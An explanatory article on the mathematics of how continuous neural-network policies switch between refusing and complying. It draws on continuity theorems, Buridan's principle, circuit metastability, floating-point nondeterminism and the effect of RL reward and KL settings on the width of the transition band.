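# How smooth learned policies switch between discrete behaviours such as refusal and compliance

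## What are a smooth policy and a sharp switch?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps an input to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. In a language model, the rule is a trained neural network. Neural networks are, with few exceptions, continuous functions, so a small enough change in the numerical input makes only a small change in the numerical output. Yet people describe the model's behaviour as separate acts, such as refusing a request or carrying it out. Topology and the way developers train and run these models both help explain how a continuous function comes to behave as if it had two settings, and how cleanly it can switch between them.

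Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts for *PluriHarms*, their study of how people judge the harmfulness of prompts. The versions range from level 0.0 (completely benign) to level 1.0 (unambiguously harmful), and they calibrated the scale by showing the model a set of requests about locks. At 0.0, the user asks how an ordinary door lock (a pin tumbler lock) works inside. At 0.5, the user wants ways to open basic locks without lock-picks, maybe with everyday items. At 1.0, the user wants steps for picking a typical house lock fast, quietly and without a trace. We call this level the hazard of the request, x. Few people would object to a full answer at x = 0 or to a refusal at x = 1.

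When 100 American raters scored 150 of the prompts for harm, their scores varied most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. Average scores rose with the level, but the rank correlation was 0.59, so x orders requests only roughly, and the step from 0.4 to 0.5 may not be as large as the step from 0.8 to 0.9. Stretching the scale around the middle can therefore turn a sudden switch into a gradual one, but it doesn't change whether the switch passes through intermediate values.

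OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the published rulebook for its models, suggests what a model should do at x = 0.5. Whenever a subject has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral, factual information without detailed steps. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get a list of them, without instructions for carrying them out. For the locks, the model would explain why cheap ones open easily but leave out the procedure. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI still calls the Spec its formal framework for model behaviour.

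A reply halfway between refusing and complying does not necessarily carry half the risk. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the replies of 20 models to ambiguous requests into refusals, high-level answers on the topic, concrete answers to a safer version of the task, and direct answers. An automated grader judged 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct answers and 19% of the answers to a safer version of the task. Models may well have given high-level answers to riskier requests, so the comparison does not prove that vagueness adds danger. The grader was also least accurate on ambiguous prompts, where its harm scores differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for a single human.

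### From a request to a token

When the lock question reaches a model, the software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For each token it looks up an embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the central operation is attention, which replaces the vector at position t by a weighted average over that position and the earlier ones:

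yₜ = Σₛ≤ₜ (exp(qₜ·kₛ / √d) / Zₜ) vₛ

Here q, k and v are linear functions of the incoming vectors, d is the length of the vectors, and Zₜ makes the weights add up to 1. Other steps rescale the vectors or pass them through simple nonlinear functions. All of these operations are continuous, and a chain of continuous functions is continuous. The common "mixture-of-experts" design is an exception, because a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the choice of sub-network can change abruptly.

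At the end of the stack the network gives every token on its list a raw score, the logit z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the model's operator can set. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between logits, and a high one shrinks them. Softmax is also continuous for any T above zero.

The next step, decoding, chooses one token and is not continuous. Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Suppose the lock question at x = 0.5 has only two possible first tokens, "Sorry" with a logit of 2.0 and "Basic" with a logit of 1.9. At T = 1 the model opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.525. If a slight rewording swaps the two logits, that probability drops to 0.475. It would take hundreds of samples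 at T = 1 to notice the change, but greedy decoding would switch from always choosing "Sorry" to always choosing "Basic". At T = 0.1 the same rewording moves the probability of "Sorry" from 0.73 to 0.27. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

Text is also discrete. No request lies halfway between two neighbouring wordings, so it is unclear whether a network's behaviour between real inputs tells us anything about how it handles real ones. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) tested such in-between inputs in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*. They gave Llama 3 the question "Are ★ red?", where the star stood for a vector on the straight line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". As the vector moved along the line, the output changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". When they asked for the most common colour of the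 star instead, the answer was "red" at one end, "yellow" at the other and "green" in the middle. The experiment shows that the network responds in an orderly way to inputs between tokens, and that its behaviour there need not be a compromise between the behaviours at either end. However, no user can type such an input, and a question about fruit is very different from a request that a model might refuse.

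### The terms in words and formulas

A function f is continuous at an input a if one can hold its output as close as one likes to f(a) by staying close enough to a. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

‖b − a‖ < δ implies ‖f(b) − f(a)‖ < ε.

The definition puts no limit on how fast f may change. The Lipschitz constant does. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of different inputs:

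L = sup ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖

Some continuous functions have no finite L. The square root is one, because its slope grows without limit as its input approaches zero. The main parts of a transformer have a finite L under reasonable conditions. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) gives a bound for layer normalisation, the step that rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. A small positive constant under the root in the denominator prevents division by zero. For attention, Castin, Ablin and Peyré proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) that on any bounded and closed set of inputs, L grows at most like √n, where n is the number of tokens, so making a prompt four times as long doubles the bound. For very long inputs, they found a different bound that does not depend on n.

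A space S is connected if it is all in one piece. Formally, there are no two non-empty open sets U and V with

U ∪ V = S and U ∩ V = ∅.

The interval of hazards from 0 to 1 and the space of all embedding vectors are connected, but the set {refuse, comply} and the set of all possible texts are not. This matters because a continuous function cannot map a connected space onto two separate points (proof in the next section).

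Log-odds compare the probability of refusing with that of complying on a scale without ends:

ℓ(x) = ln(p_refuse(x) / p_comply(x))

The log-odds are 0 when refusal and compliance are equally likely, and about 2.2 when the odds are nine to one in favour of refusing. For a choice between two tokens, such as "Sorry" and "Basic", the log-odds are the difference between the two logits divided by the temperature. Log-odds also make it easier to see changes that look small as probabilities. If every response is either a refusal or compliance, a rise in the refusal rate from 98% to 99.8% increases the log-odds from 3.9 to 6.2.

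Finally, the transition band is the range of hazards over which the outcome is open. Writing p(x) for the probability of refusing and taking 10% and 90% as the (arbitrary) cut-offs,

B = {x : 0.1 < p(x) < 0.9}.

If p has Lipschitz constant L and rises from below 10% to above 90%, the band where it lies between those values is at least 0.8/L wide. This band covers at least two fifths of the scale from harmless to dangerous when L = 2, but can be as narrow as a hundredth of the scale when L = 80.

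### Three meanings of 50%

"The model refuses half the time" can mean very different things, and the literature does not always distinguish them. One example is a mild question from the middle of the lock family, in which a user who has lost a key asks how people open a cheap padlock without picks.

The probability of refusal may change steeply. Suppose it is 2% at x = 0.49 and 98% at x = 0.51. Asked about "my padlock", the model replies, "A locksmith can open it in minutes, or you can cut it off if you don't need to keep it." Asked about "a padlock", it replies, "I can't help with opening locks." The probability is 50% somewhere between the two, but hardly any real questions fall at that point. A tester who tried both wordings would count one refusal in two and might never see a prompt with a refusal probability near 50%.

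A mixture is a policy that sometimes fully does one thing and sometimes fully does the other. If a user sends the same prompt ten times, five replies might recommend the locksmith and the cutters without reservation, and the other five might read "I can't help with opening locks." The 50% refusal rate is for a single prompt, and only repeated sampling reveals it.

A blend is a single output that lies between two behaviours or contains parts of both. With a blend, all ten replies are alike: "Cheap padlocks open easily because their parts fit loosely, and a locksmith can deal with yours. I won't describe the technique." Here, 50% is a judgement of how much of the request each reply fulfils, not a probability. Whether a blend is good depends on the task. The padlock reply is sensible, but if a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two paths leads to a collision.

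One model can fit all of these descriptions. A policy with a steep switch is still a mixture inside its narrow transition band, as long as the software samples its replies. If the model also has a stable middle reply that blends answering and refusing, it has two switches instead of one, from full answer to blend and from blend to refusal, each with its own transition band.

Published examples often leave open which case they show. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical values for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the request phrased as a dry calculation and flatly refused the one that began by asking how to light the charge. The replies suggest a steep switch, as does the model's reasoning text, which mentions the policy only in the second case, but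 the figure shows only one reply per prompt. If o3 had refused each prompt at random half the time, the two replies would still have differed in half of all such trials.

In language, a useful blend is usually a partial answer, a single response that gives some of what the user asked for and withholds or qualifies the rest. What counts as partial is a matter of convention. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale of refusal on which level 2, "soft/partial refusal", covers both a reply that leaves out key details and one that declines the exact request but offers a safe alternative. The grader must pick the highest level clearly present, which pushes doubtful cases towards refusal. Uppaal and colleagues distinguish omission from reframing, with good reason, since they found a gap in safety between the two. Partial answers can also arise for reasons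 other than danger. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) includes questions about events after a model's training data ends, where a proper reply may answer only as far as the model's knowledge goes. A later section reports measurements of how common partial answers are.

### How developers train refusal

Refusal comes from training that developers add after a model has learned to predict text, typically in two stages. They first train the network on demonstrations, which pair a prompt with a good reply, to raise the probability it gives to the tokens of that reply. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own replies, a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward, and training raises the probability of replies that score well.

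The scoring decides whether the middle has a place of its own. Yuan and colleagues write that OpenAI used to teach its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Under the newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, the demonstrations contain three kinds of reply (a direct answer, high-level guidance within the safety rules, and a refusal that points to alternatives), and the reward is a product:

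r = h · s

Both factors, h and s, range from 0 to 1. Helpfulness h also includes constructive alternatives, and s measures how closely the reply follows the safety rules. To illustrate with invented numbers, at x = 0.5 a full set of instructions might score 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a partial answer 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

Other schemes still include a yes-or-no judgment. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages a graded helpfulness score with a second model's judgment of whether the reply is a refusal. That judgment has no middle value, so a partial answer must count as either a refusal or a non-refusal.

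Developers can score only the finite set of prompts they train on. At every other point on the scale from x = 0 to x = 1, the probability of refusing is whatever the fitted function gives.

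## Can a continuous function switch cleanly between two outputs?

A continuous function on a connected space cannot switch cleanly between two outputs. Here, a clean switch means that the output is always exactly one of two separate values and that each value occurs for some input. More generally, every continuous function from a connected space to a discrete set, such as {refuse, comply}, is constant.

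To prove it, set the distance between any two different points of D to 1. Because f is continuous, every input a has some δ > 0 such that f(b) lies within 1/2 of f(a) whenever b lies within δ of a. No two different points of D are that close together, so f(b) = f(a). In other words, f does not change at all in a small ball around a. Now pick any input a₀ and divide S into

U = {x : f(x) = f(a₀)} and V = {x : f(x) ≠ f(a₀)}.

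A set is open if each of its points has a small ball around it that lies inside the set, so U and V are both open. They do not overlap, and together they make up S. A connected space cannot be split into two non-empty open sets that do not overlap. Since U contains a₀, V must be empty, so f equals f(a₀) everywhere on S.

The theorem causes practical problems in programming languages that calculate with exact real numbers instead of rounded ones. *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* (Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues, 2018) states it for maps to the Booleans, true and false. A continuous map from a space to the Booleans amounts to two open sets, one for each value, that cover the space without overlapping. On the real line, one of these sets must be empty, so the map must be constant. A program in such a language therefore cannot tell, for every real number, whether it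 is greater than zero.

In one dimension, the intermediate value theorem gives the same result. Let p(x) be the probability of refusing at hazard x, with p(0) = 0.02 and p(1) = 0.98. If p is continuous, it takes every value in between. We can find a hazard where p = 0.5 by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1, each time keeping a half with p ≤ 0.5 at its left end and p ≥ 0.5 at its right end. The intervals shrink to a single point x*. By continuity, the values of p at the left ends and at the right ends both converge to p(x*). The left-end values are all at most 0.5 and the right-end values are all at least 0.5, so p(x*) = 0.5. Ten halvings locate x* to within a thousandth of the scale.

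Since p is a probability, it can take any value in a connected interval, so the theorem allows it to change, but it has to pass through the values in between. This remains true in an embedding space with thousands of dimensions. Along any unbroken path from an input that the model refuses to one that it answers, p is a continuous function of one variable, so it equals 0.5 somewhere on the path. The undecided inputs, where p = 0.5, therefore separate the two regions. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) applies similar reasoning to filters that rewrite prompts, as a later section discusses.

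### The least width of the transition band

The wall can be very thin. How thin depends on the Lipschitz constant L. Suppose p starts at or below ε and later reaches 1 − ε, where ε is less than one half. Let b be the first hazard at which p = 1 − ε, and let a be the last hazard before b at which p = ε. Between a and b the probability lies strictly between the two values, and by the definition of L

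1 − 2ε = p(b) − p(a) ≤ L(b − a), so b − a ≥ (1 − 2ε)/L.

When ε = 0.1, this bound is the 0.8/L from the previous section. No tighter bound holds in general, because a straight ramp of slope L attains this one.

A smoother curve needs more room. If the log-odds of refusing rise in a straight line with slope k, the probability follows the logistic curve

p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − c))),

where c is the hazard at which p = 0.5. The curve is steepest there, with L = k/4, and it takes a distance of (2/k) ln((1 − ε)/ε) to climb from ε to 1 − ε. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/k, compared with a minimum of 3.2/k for that L. Going from 1% to 99% takes 9.2/k, compared with a minimum of 3.9/k. Most of the extra width comes from the flat ends of the curve, so a model can look decisive around the midpoint and still make the occasional odd choice a good way from it.

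Stretching the hazard scale changes these widths too: at twice the length, L halves and the band becomes twice as wide.

### What a designer can give up

The simplest way to get a sharper switch is to increase L. The theorem's assumptions still hold, but the policy then treats some pairs of nearly identical requests in opposite ways.

A continuous function can also switch cleanly if the input space has gaps. If no request falls between x = 0.49 and x = 0.51, p can be exactly 0 on one side of the gap and exactly 1 on the other, and still be continuous at every input that exists. Prompts leave gaps because they are made of discrete tokens. A later section covers how much changing a single word can affect the output.

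A designer can also add a discontinuous last step, as greedy decoding does. In a small example from *Artificial Rosetta Stone* (2026), a paper on reconstructing raga melodies, one candidate has the score u, the other has the score −u, and the rule always chooses the higher. It chooses the first candidate at u = 1/n and the second at u = −1/n. As n grows, these two inputs get arbitrarily close, but the outputs stay one unit apart. The rule therefore has no finite L, and near a tie a tiny error in the scores can change the outcome. Restoring stability requires either keeping the scores away from ties or replacing the choice with a smooth function such as softmax.

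Sherman and colleagues study two further options, both of which keep a weakened form of continuity. They start from the open sets P and Q. If these sets no longer have to cover the whole space, the decision is partial, meaning it is undefined at some inputs. A partial comparison with zero returns true for x > 0, false for x < 0, and nothing at x = 0. At zero, a program that works with successively better approximations of x would refine them forever, because no approximation is enough to tell whether x is positive or negative.

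If the sets may overlap instead, the decision is nondeterministic, meaning the same input may produce different answers. For a chosen tolerance ε, the program may return true whenever x > −ε and false whenever x < ε. Every number meets at least one of these conditions, so the program always finishes. Numbers between −ε and ε meet both, and the answer then depends on which series of approximations to the number the program receives. Unlike a mixture, this kind of decision involves no probabilities, and its definition only states which answers are allowed for each input.

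Sherman and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car that approaches a traffic light as it turns yellow. The policy sets a constant acceleration, and the car must be either short of the junction or past it when the light turns red. The car's possible positions and speeds form a connected space, but the safe outcomes form two separate pieces. A car that is far away cannot get through in time, and one that has passed the junction cannot go back, so a safe policy must produce outcomes in both pieces, which the theorem shows is impossible for a continuous policy.

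The car fails even where it could safely either stop or drive through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car travels at 15 metres per second, yellow lasts 4 seconds, and the junction is 20 metres long. The car can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s², and must clear either edge by a metre. By the paper's formulas, it can get through from anywhere closer than 63 metres and stop from anywhere further away than about 20 metres. Between those distances, either choice is safe. But if the chosen acceleration changes continuously with distance, from speeding up to braking, then at some distance in that range the car will be in the middle of the junction when the light turns red. The nondeterministic program avoids this by checking whether the car can get through and whether it can stop, then acting on a condition that holds. Sherman and colleagues wrote it in a few lines of Marshall,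 a language for exact real arithmetic. They also state the limits on speed, acceleration and junction length under which at least one of the conditions always holds.

### Buridan's ass

The partial comparison gets stuck at a single point. Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that every physical decision-maker faces a version of the same problem, and that it affects a whole range of inputs. He starts from a puzzle associated with the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, in which an ass exactly halfway between two bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer one of them.

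One bale is at position 0 and the other at position 1. The ass starts at x, and its position at time t is Aₜ(x). An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that, because the ass is a physical mechanism, Aₜ(x) is a continuous function of x. So Aₜ(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1 for a range of starting points of positive width, and an ass that starts in this range has not reached either bale by time t. Such a range exists for every t, including the time at which the ass dies of hunger.

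In a simple model, the ass's distance from the midpoint doubles every minute until it reaches a bale. After t minutes, the starting points from which it has not yet reached a bale cover a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of the line. This undecided range is about a thousandth of the line after ten minutes and less than 10⁻¹⁸ of it after an hour, but its width is never zero. Across the range, Aₜ is a straight ramp of slope L = 2ᵗ, so the switch gets steeper with time. The range is exactly 1/L wide, the smallest width that the Lipschitz bound allows for a full climb from 0 to 1.

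Lamport's principle is that no mechanism can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision about a continuous input within a fixed time. His example is a driver at a railway crossing without a gate. A driver who reaches the stop sign long before the train does crosses the track, and one who arrives after the train has reached the crossing waits for it to pass. The car's position when the train arrives is a continuous function of when the driver reached the sign, so for some arrival times the car is on the track. In practice, such a driver would start to cross and then hesitate. A gate makes an accident less likely but can't rule it out, because a hesitant driver may still be under the gate as it comes down.

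Indecision is dangerous when there is a deadline. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can avoid hitting it by slowing down more the closer he is to hitting it head-on. Once he stops, he is in the position of the ass, and may take any length of time to choose a side. Two aircraft on a collision course cannot stop, and Lamport shows that they can still collide even though they have more directions to choose from. If we treat one as a fixed balloon, the other's starting points far to the left, right, top and bottom form a loop, and from each of them the plane passes the balloon on the corresponding side. The points where it passes therefore form a loop around the balloon. If we shrink the loop of starting points to a single point, the loop of passage points shrinks too and must at some stage cross the balloon, so there is a starting point from which the plane hits it.

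### The glitch proof

Engineers met the same problem in the arbiter, a circuit that determines which of two signals came first. Lamport and Palais's *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (1976) gives a general proof. Engineers call it a "glitch" when a circuit hangs between its two answers. The paper's arbiter receives one pulse on each of two input wires, a and b. It should output a positive pulse if the pulse on a came first and a negative pulse if the pulse on b came first. If the two arrive too close together to tell apart, either output is acceptable, but the arbiter must give one of them.

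Lamport and Palais treat the device as a function Δ from the whole history of the input voltages to the whole history of the output voltage. They count two histories as close if they stay close throughout a long stretch around time zero. By this measure, a pulse that comes later and later approaches the flat line at zero volts, which is the output of a device that never decides, because the pulse eventually falls outside any fixed stretch.

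1. Δ is continuous. Similar input histories lead to similar output histories.
2. The input histories are path-connected, which means that an unbroken path joins any two of them. To get from "a first" to "b first", one slides the arrival times past each other.
3. The outputs that contain a decision before some fixed time r are not path-connected. They consist of early positive pulses and early negative pulses, and no path within the set leads from one kind to the other.

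A continuous function maps a path of inputs to a path of outputs, so by parts 1 and 2 the outputs must be path-connected. By part 3 they cannot all contain a decision before time r, so some input leaves the device undecided at time r, however large r is. Without a deadline, a path does exist. It can be built by delaying the positive pulse until only the flat line remains, then introducing a negative pulse arbitrarily late and moving it earlier.

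Parts 2 and 3 are usually easy, but Part 1 depends on the physics. If ordinary differential equations describe the device, continuity follows from fairly natural assumptions. For devices that need partial differential equations, Lamport and Palais knew of no general result.

Lamport and Palais reply to three common proposals for getting around the principle. One is to have the device make an arbitrary choice whenever it has trouble deciding, which only adds another outcome to choose from. In Lamport's version, a driver who plans to stop whenever he can't decide still has to determine whether he is in that situation.

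Some inputs will still hang the device even though noise can knock it off balance. Lamport and Palais treat noise as one more input, which nobody can predict, so it can make it impossible to say which inputs will hang the device. Lamport compares this to a ball on a knife edge. Vibrations prevent anyone from balancing it there on purpose, but if the ball lands at random, they are as likely to keep it up as to make it fall.

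The most subtle objection is that a flip-flop, the circuit that stores a single bit, seems to be discontinuous because it ends up in one of two stable states from a continuous range of starting states. The map from starting states to final states is indeed discontinuous, but the proof does not need that map to be continuous. In the model of the ass, Aₜ is a continuous ramp at every finite time t and becomes a step only in the limit of infinite time, which a device with a deadline never reaches.

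Lamport left open whether anyone has ever died at a railway crossing because of the principle, since investigators would not think to look for it. Philosophers have applied the principle to people, reasoning that if we also respond continuously to continuous inputs, even a perfectly rational person cannot be sure of deciding by a given time. According to one argument, responsibility for omissions differs from responsibility for actions, since a person who failed to act in time may have been stuck in indecision. But the principle doesn't specify how often such indecision occurs, and one case in a trillion decisions would satisfy it.

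### How long a circuit stays undecided

Engineers do have rates for the undecided state in circuits, which they call metastability. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a golf ball resting on top of a hump, where the slightest disturbance sends it down one side or the other. In a flip-flop, two inverters, each of which turns a high voltage into a low one and vice versa, form a loop and hold each other in place. If the input changes just as the clock triggers the circuit to read it, both inverters can end up near the middle voltage.

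Let V be the difference between the two voltages. Near the middle, each inverter amplifies the other's deviation, and V grows in proportion to itself:

dV/dt = V/τ, so V(t) = V₀ exp(t/τ).

The time constant τ depends on the circuit. The flip-flop has decided once V reaches some threshold V₁, which takes a time of τ ln(V₁/V₀). If V₀ were exactly zero, it would take forever. Now suppose that every starting difference smaller than V₁ is equally likely. The circuit is still undecided at time t if V₀ was smaller than V₁ exp(−t/τ), and the chance of this is

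P(undecided at time t) = exp(−t/τ).

Each additional τ of waiting divides the chance by e, or about 2.7. The chance is 0.7% after 5τ, 0.005% after 10τ, and two in a billion after 20τ.

In Ginosar's example, a chip has a clock rate of 1 GHz, a τ of 10 picoseconds and an input that changes once every ten clock cycles. A change within a window of 20 picoseconds can make the flip-flop metastable, which happens about two million times a second. But if the circuit waits one clock cycle, or 100τ, before using the result, the average time between failures is 4 × 10²⁹ years. At low voltage and high temperature, τ might rise to 100 picoseconds. The same wait is then only 10τ, and the chip fails every minute or two, even with a much less active input. Tripling the wait increases the interval to about 1,000 years.

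In practice, a short wait solves the problem if the designer knows about it. Lamport suspects that some early computers failed once or twice a week because their designers didn't know about it. Long delays are rare in ordinary use, but he notes that a test circuit that searches for the inputs that leave an arbiter undecided can make it hang for milliseconds, when it normally decides within a microsecond.

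### What carries over to a neural network

A neural network never hangs like this, because a forward pass, which is one run through all the layers, performs a fixed number of operations for a prompt of a given length and then stops. Under Lamport's principle, a continuous mechanism can't guarantee a discrete output in a limited time, so the forward pass produces a continuous one. On an input that would leave the ass standing still, the network returns log-odds near 0, which is a probability near 0.5.

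Sampling then produces a discrete choice. In the two-token example, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "Sorry" if the number is smaller than p. This comparison is discontinuous, yet it takes no longer when the two numbers are close, because both are already stored as bits. As Lamport explains, the voltage of a stored bit lies in one of two separate ranges, and the computer never reads it while it is changing. The gap between these ranges lets the computer compare the numbers in a fixed time. Lamport's principle still applies where a computer takes in signals from outside, such as video, but the text of a prompt is digital before the model receives it.

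Sampling differs from the nondeterministic comparison of Sherman and colleagues, although both can give different outputs for the same input. Their comparison never gives the wrong answer outside the overlap. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model sampled at any temperature above zero could in principle comply even at x = 1.

The theorem is also weaker for networks run on computers, which store numbers in floating-point formats with only finitely many values. Any function on a finite set of numbers is continuous because there are gaps between them. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* that networks using this arithmetic can exactly represent every function between sets of floating-point numbers, for most common activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers). The first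 layer must be able to distinguish any two different inputs, which a network built on a correctly rounded cosine cannot always do. So a network exists that returns 0 for one floating-point number and 1 for the next. However, the proof constructs such a network by hand and does not show that training would find one.

Even that jump has a finite slope if we join the points with a straight line. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are 1/256 apart, so a jump from 0 to 1 between them has a slope of 256. In the 32-bit format float32, the slope could be almost 17 million. The theorem for real numbers therefore holds as an approximation, which is better when the grid is finer relative to the transition band. Lamport takes the same view of his own principle. He argues that measurements of finite precision cannot show that a device is continuous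 or that it would need unlimited time to decide, so we can conclude only that some decisions may take much longer than usual.

Rounding also affects greedy decoding, which should give the same answer every time. Adding numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum, and the order can depend on how many other prompts the machine is processing. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. Over 32,640 steps, the most probable token changed 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in the finer 16-bit format float16, and never in float32. When they ran the text alone twice, nothing changed. In a separate float16 test, all 62 changes happened where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*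 (2025) also found that greedy outputs differed between types and numbers of graphics processors, with almost no variation in float32.

Greedy decoding on real hardware is therefore close to the nondeterministic comparison, with rounding error as the tolerance. The output is fixed when the logits are far apart, but near a tie either token may be chosen, depending on which other users' prompts share the batch. In bfloat16, the smallest change that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw in the gap between the top two logits was 0.0625, and one change in a thousand was larger than 0.375. Changes of that size could reverse the gap of 0.1 between "Sorry" and "Basic" in the previous section. Float32 makes the smallest change thousands of times smaller but needs roughly twice the memory and computation.

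## What makes a learned switch steep or gradual?

In the logistic curve from the previous section, the log-odds of refusing rise linearly with x, ℓ(x) = k(x − c), so k sets the steepness of the switch and c sets its midpoint. The rewards, the labels and the length of training determine k, which developers do not set directly.

### Steepness and width

Between a refusal rate of 1% and one of 99%, the log-odds rise by 9.19, so the climb takes a width of

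W = 9.19/k.

For a switch with its midpoint at c = 0.5, this gives:

| k | Width W | Band from 1% to 99% | p at x = 0.40 | p at x = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.919 | 0.04 to 0.96 | 27% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.0919 | 0.454 to 0.546 | 0.005% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.00919 | 0.4954 to 0.5046 | practically 0 | 0.005% |

At k = 10, the model refuses almost any request on some tries and complies on others. Even a mild request at x = 0.2 is refused about one time in twenty. At k = 1,000, the model's replies vary between tries only when a request is almost perfectly balanced.

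The eleven hazard levels of *PluriHarms* are too far apart to measure how steep a sharp switch is. If the switch has its midpoint at c = 0.55 and a steepness of k = 100, the model refuses 0.7% of the time at level 0.5 and 99.3% at level 0.6. If k = 1,000, the rates are practically 0 and 100%. A tester who sampled each prompt ten times would probably see no difference between the two models.

### What reinforcement learning aims at

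A standard form of reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. For a given prompt, let R(y) be the reward for the reply y, π(y) the probability that the policy gives to y, and π₀(y) the probability that the reference model gives to it. Training looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

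The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β is the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

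R(y) − β(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0, so ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β + C,

where C is the same for every reply to that prompt.

Now suppose that every refusal earns the same reward, R_r, and every compliant reply earns R_c. Adding up the probabilities of all refusals gives e^C · π₀(refuse) · exp(R_r/β), and the total for compliance has the same form. When we divide one by the other, e^C cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

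ℓ(x) = ℓ₀(x) + (R_r(x) − R_c(x))/β.

So the log-odds of refusing are those of the reference model plus the reward gap divided by β.

To see how β affects the band, suppose the reference model is equally likely to refuse or comply at every hazard level (ℓ₀ = 0), and the reward gap rises linearly from −1 at x = 0 to +1 at x = 1. The gap's slope is then 2, so k = 2/β. With β = 0.2, k is 10 and the band covers 92% of the scale. With β = 0.02 it covers 9%, and with β = 0.002 it covers less than 1%.

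A steeper reward has the same effect as a smaller β. If the gap rises from −1 to +1 entirely between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, its slope there is 10. Even at β = 0.2, k is then 50, and the band shrinks from 0.92 to 0.18.

A small β also weakens the reference model's influence. If that model refuses only 1% of the time at every hazard, ℓ₀ is −4.6. With the evenly rising gap, this moves the midpoint of the switch from 0.5 to 0.96 at β = 0.2, but only to 0.546 at β = 0.02. But no positive β removes a behaviour entirely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the optimal policy does too.

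In practice, some refusals score better than others. R_r then becomes β ln E₀[exp(R/β)], where E₀ is the average over the reference model's refusals, and R_c changes in the same way. As β shrinks, R_r and R_c approach the rewards of the best refusal and the best compliant answer, so the position of the switch depends mainly on how those two rewards compare.

The solution also applies to more than two behaviours, since each behaviour's share is proportional to π₀ · exp(R/β). The invented scores for the lock question at x = 0.5 under OpenAI's product reward were 0.27 for full instructions, 0.1 for a curt refusal and 0.6 for a partial answer. If the reference model gives all three equal probability, the partial answer gets 43% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1. A small β therefore makes the switches on both sides of a partial answer steeper without eliminating it.

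All of this describes the optimum, which a real network may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. When β is small, even a slightly higher share of valid outputs outweighs any drift from the reference model. A language model can raise that share most easily by concentrating on a few outputs it can produce reliably, so training tends to collapse the model onto them. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. For refusals, it would mean that a steep switch often comes with a stock sentence.

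### Vague and inconsistent labels

People who label requests don't all draw the line between compliance and refusal in the same place, and the *PluriHarms* raters disagreed most around the middle of the scale. As a simple model, suppose each rater wants a refusal above a personal threshold and compliance below it, and the thresholds are spread evenly over an interval of width w around 0.5. Let q(x) be the share of raters who want a refusal at x.

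If developers train on these labels as demonstrations, the average loss at x is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. The model learns to refuse as often as the raters would, so its band from 1% to 99% is 0.98w wide. More training does not narrow it.

Reinforcement learning usually makes the band much narrower. Suppose a reply gets a reward of 1 when a randomly chosen rater approves of it and 0 otherwise. The average reward is q for refusing and 1 − q for complying, so the gap is 2q − 1, which has a slope of 2/w. With an undecided reference model, k = 2/(wβ) and the band is about 4.6wβ wide. For thresholds spread from 0.3 to 0.7 and β = 0.02, the width is 0.037, compared with 0.39 for the demonstrations. Under either method, doubling the spread of the thresholds doubles the width of the band.

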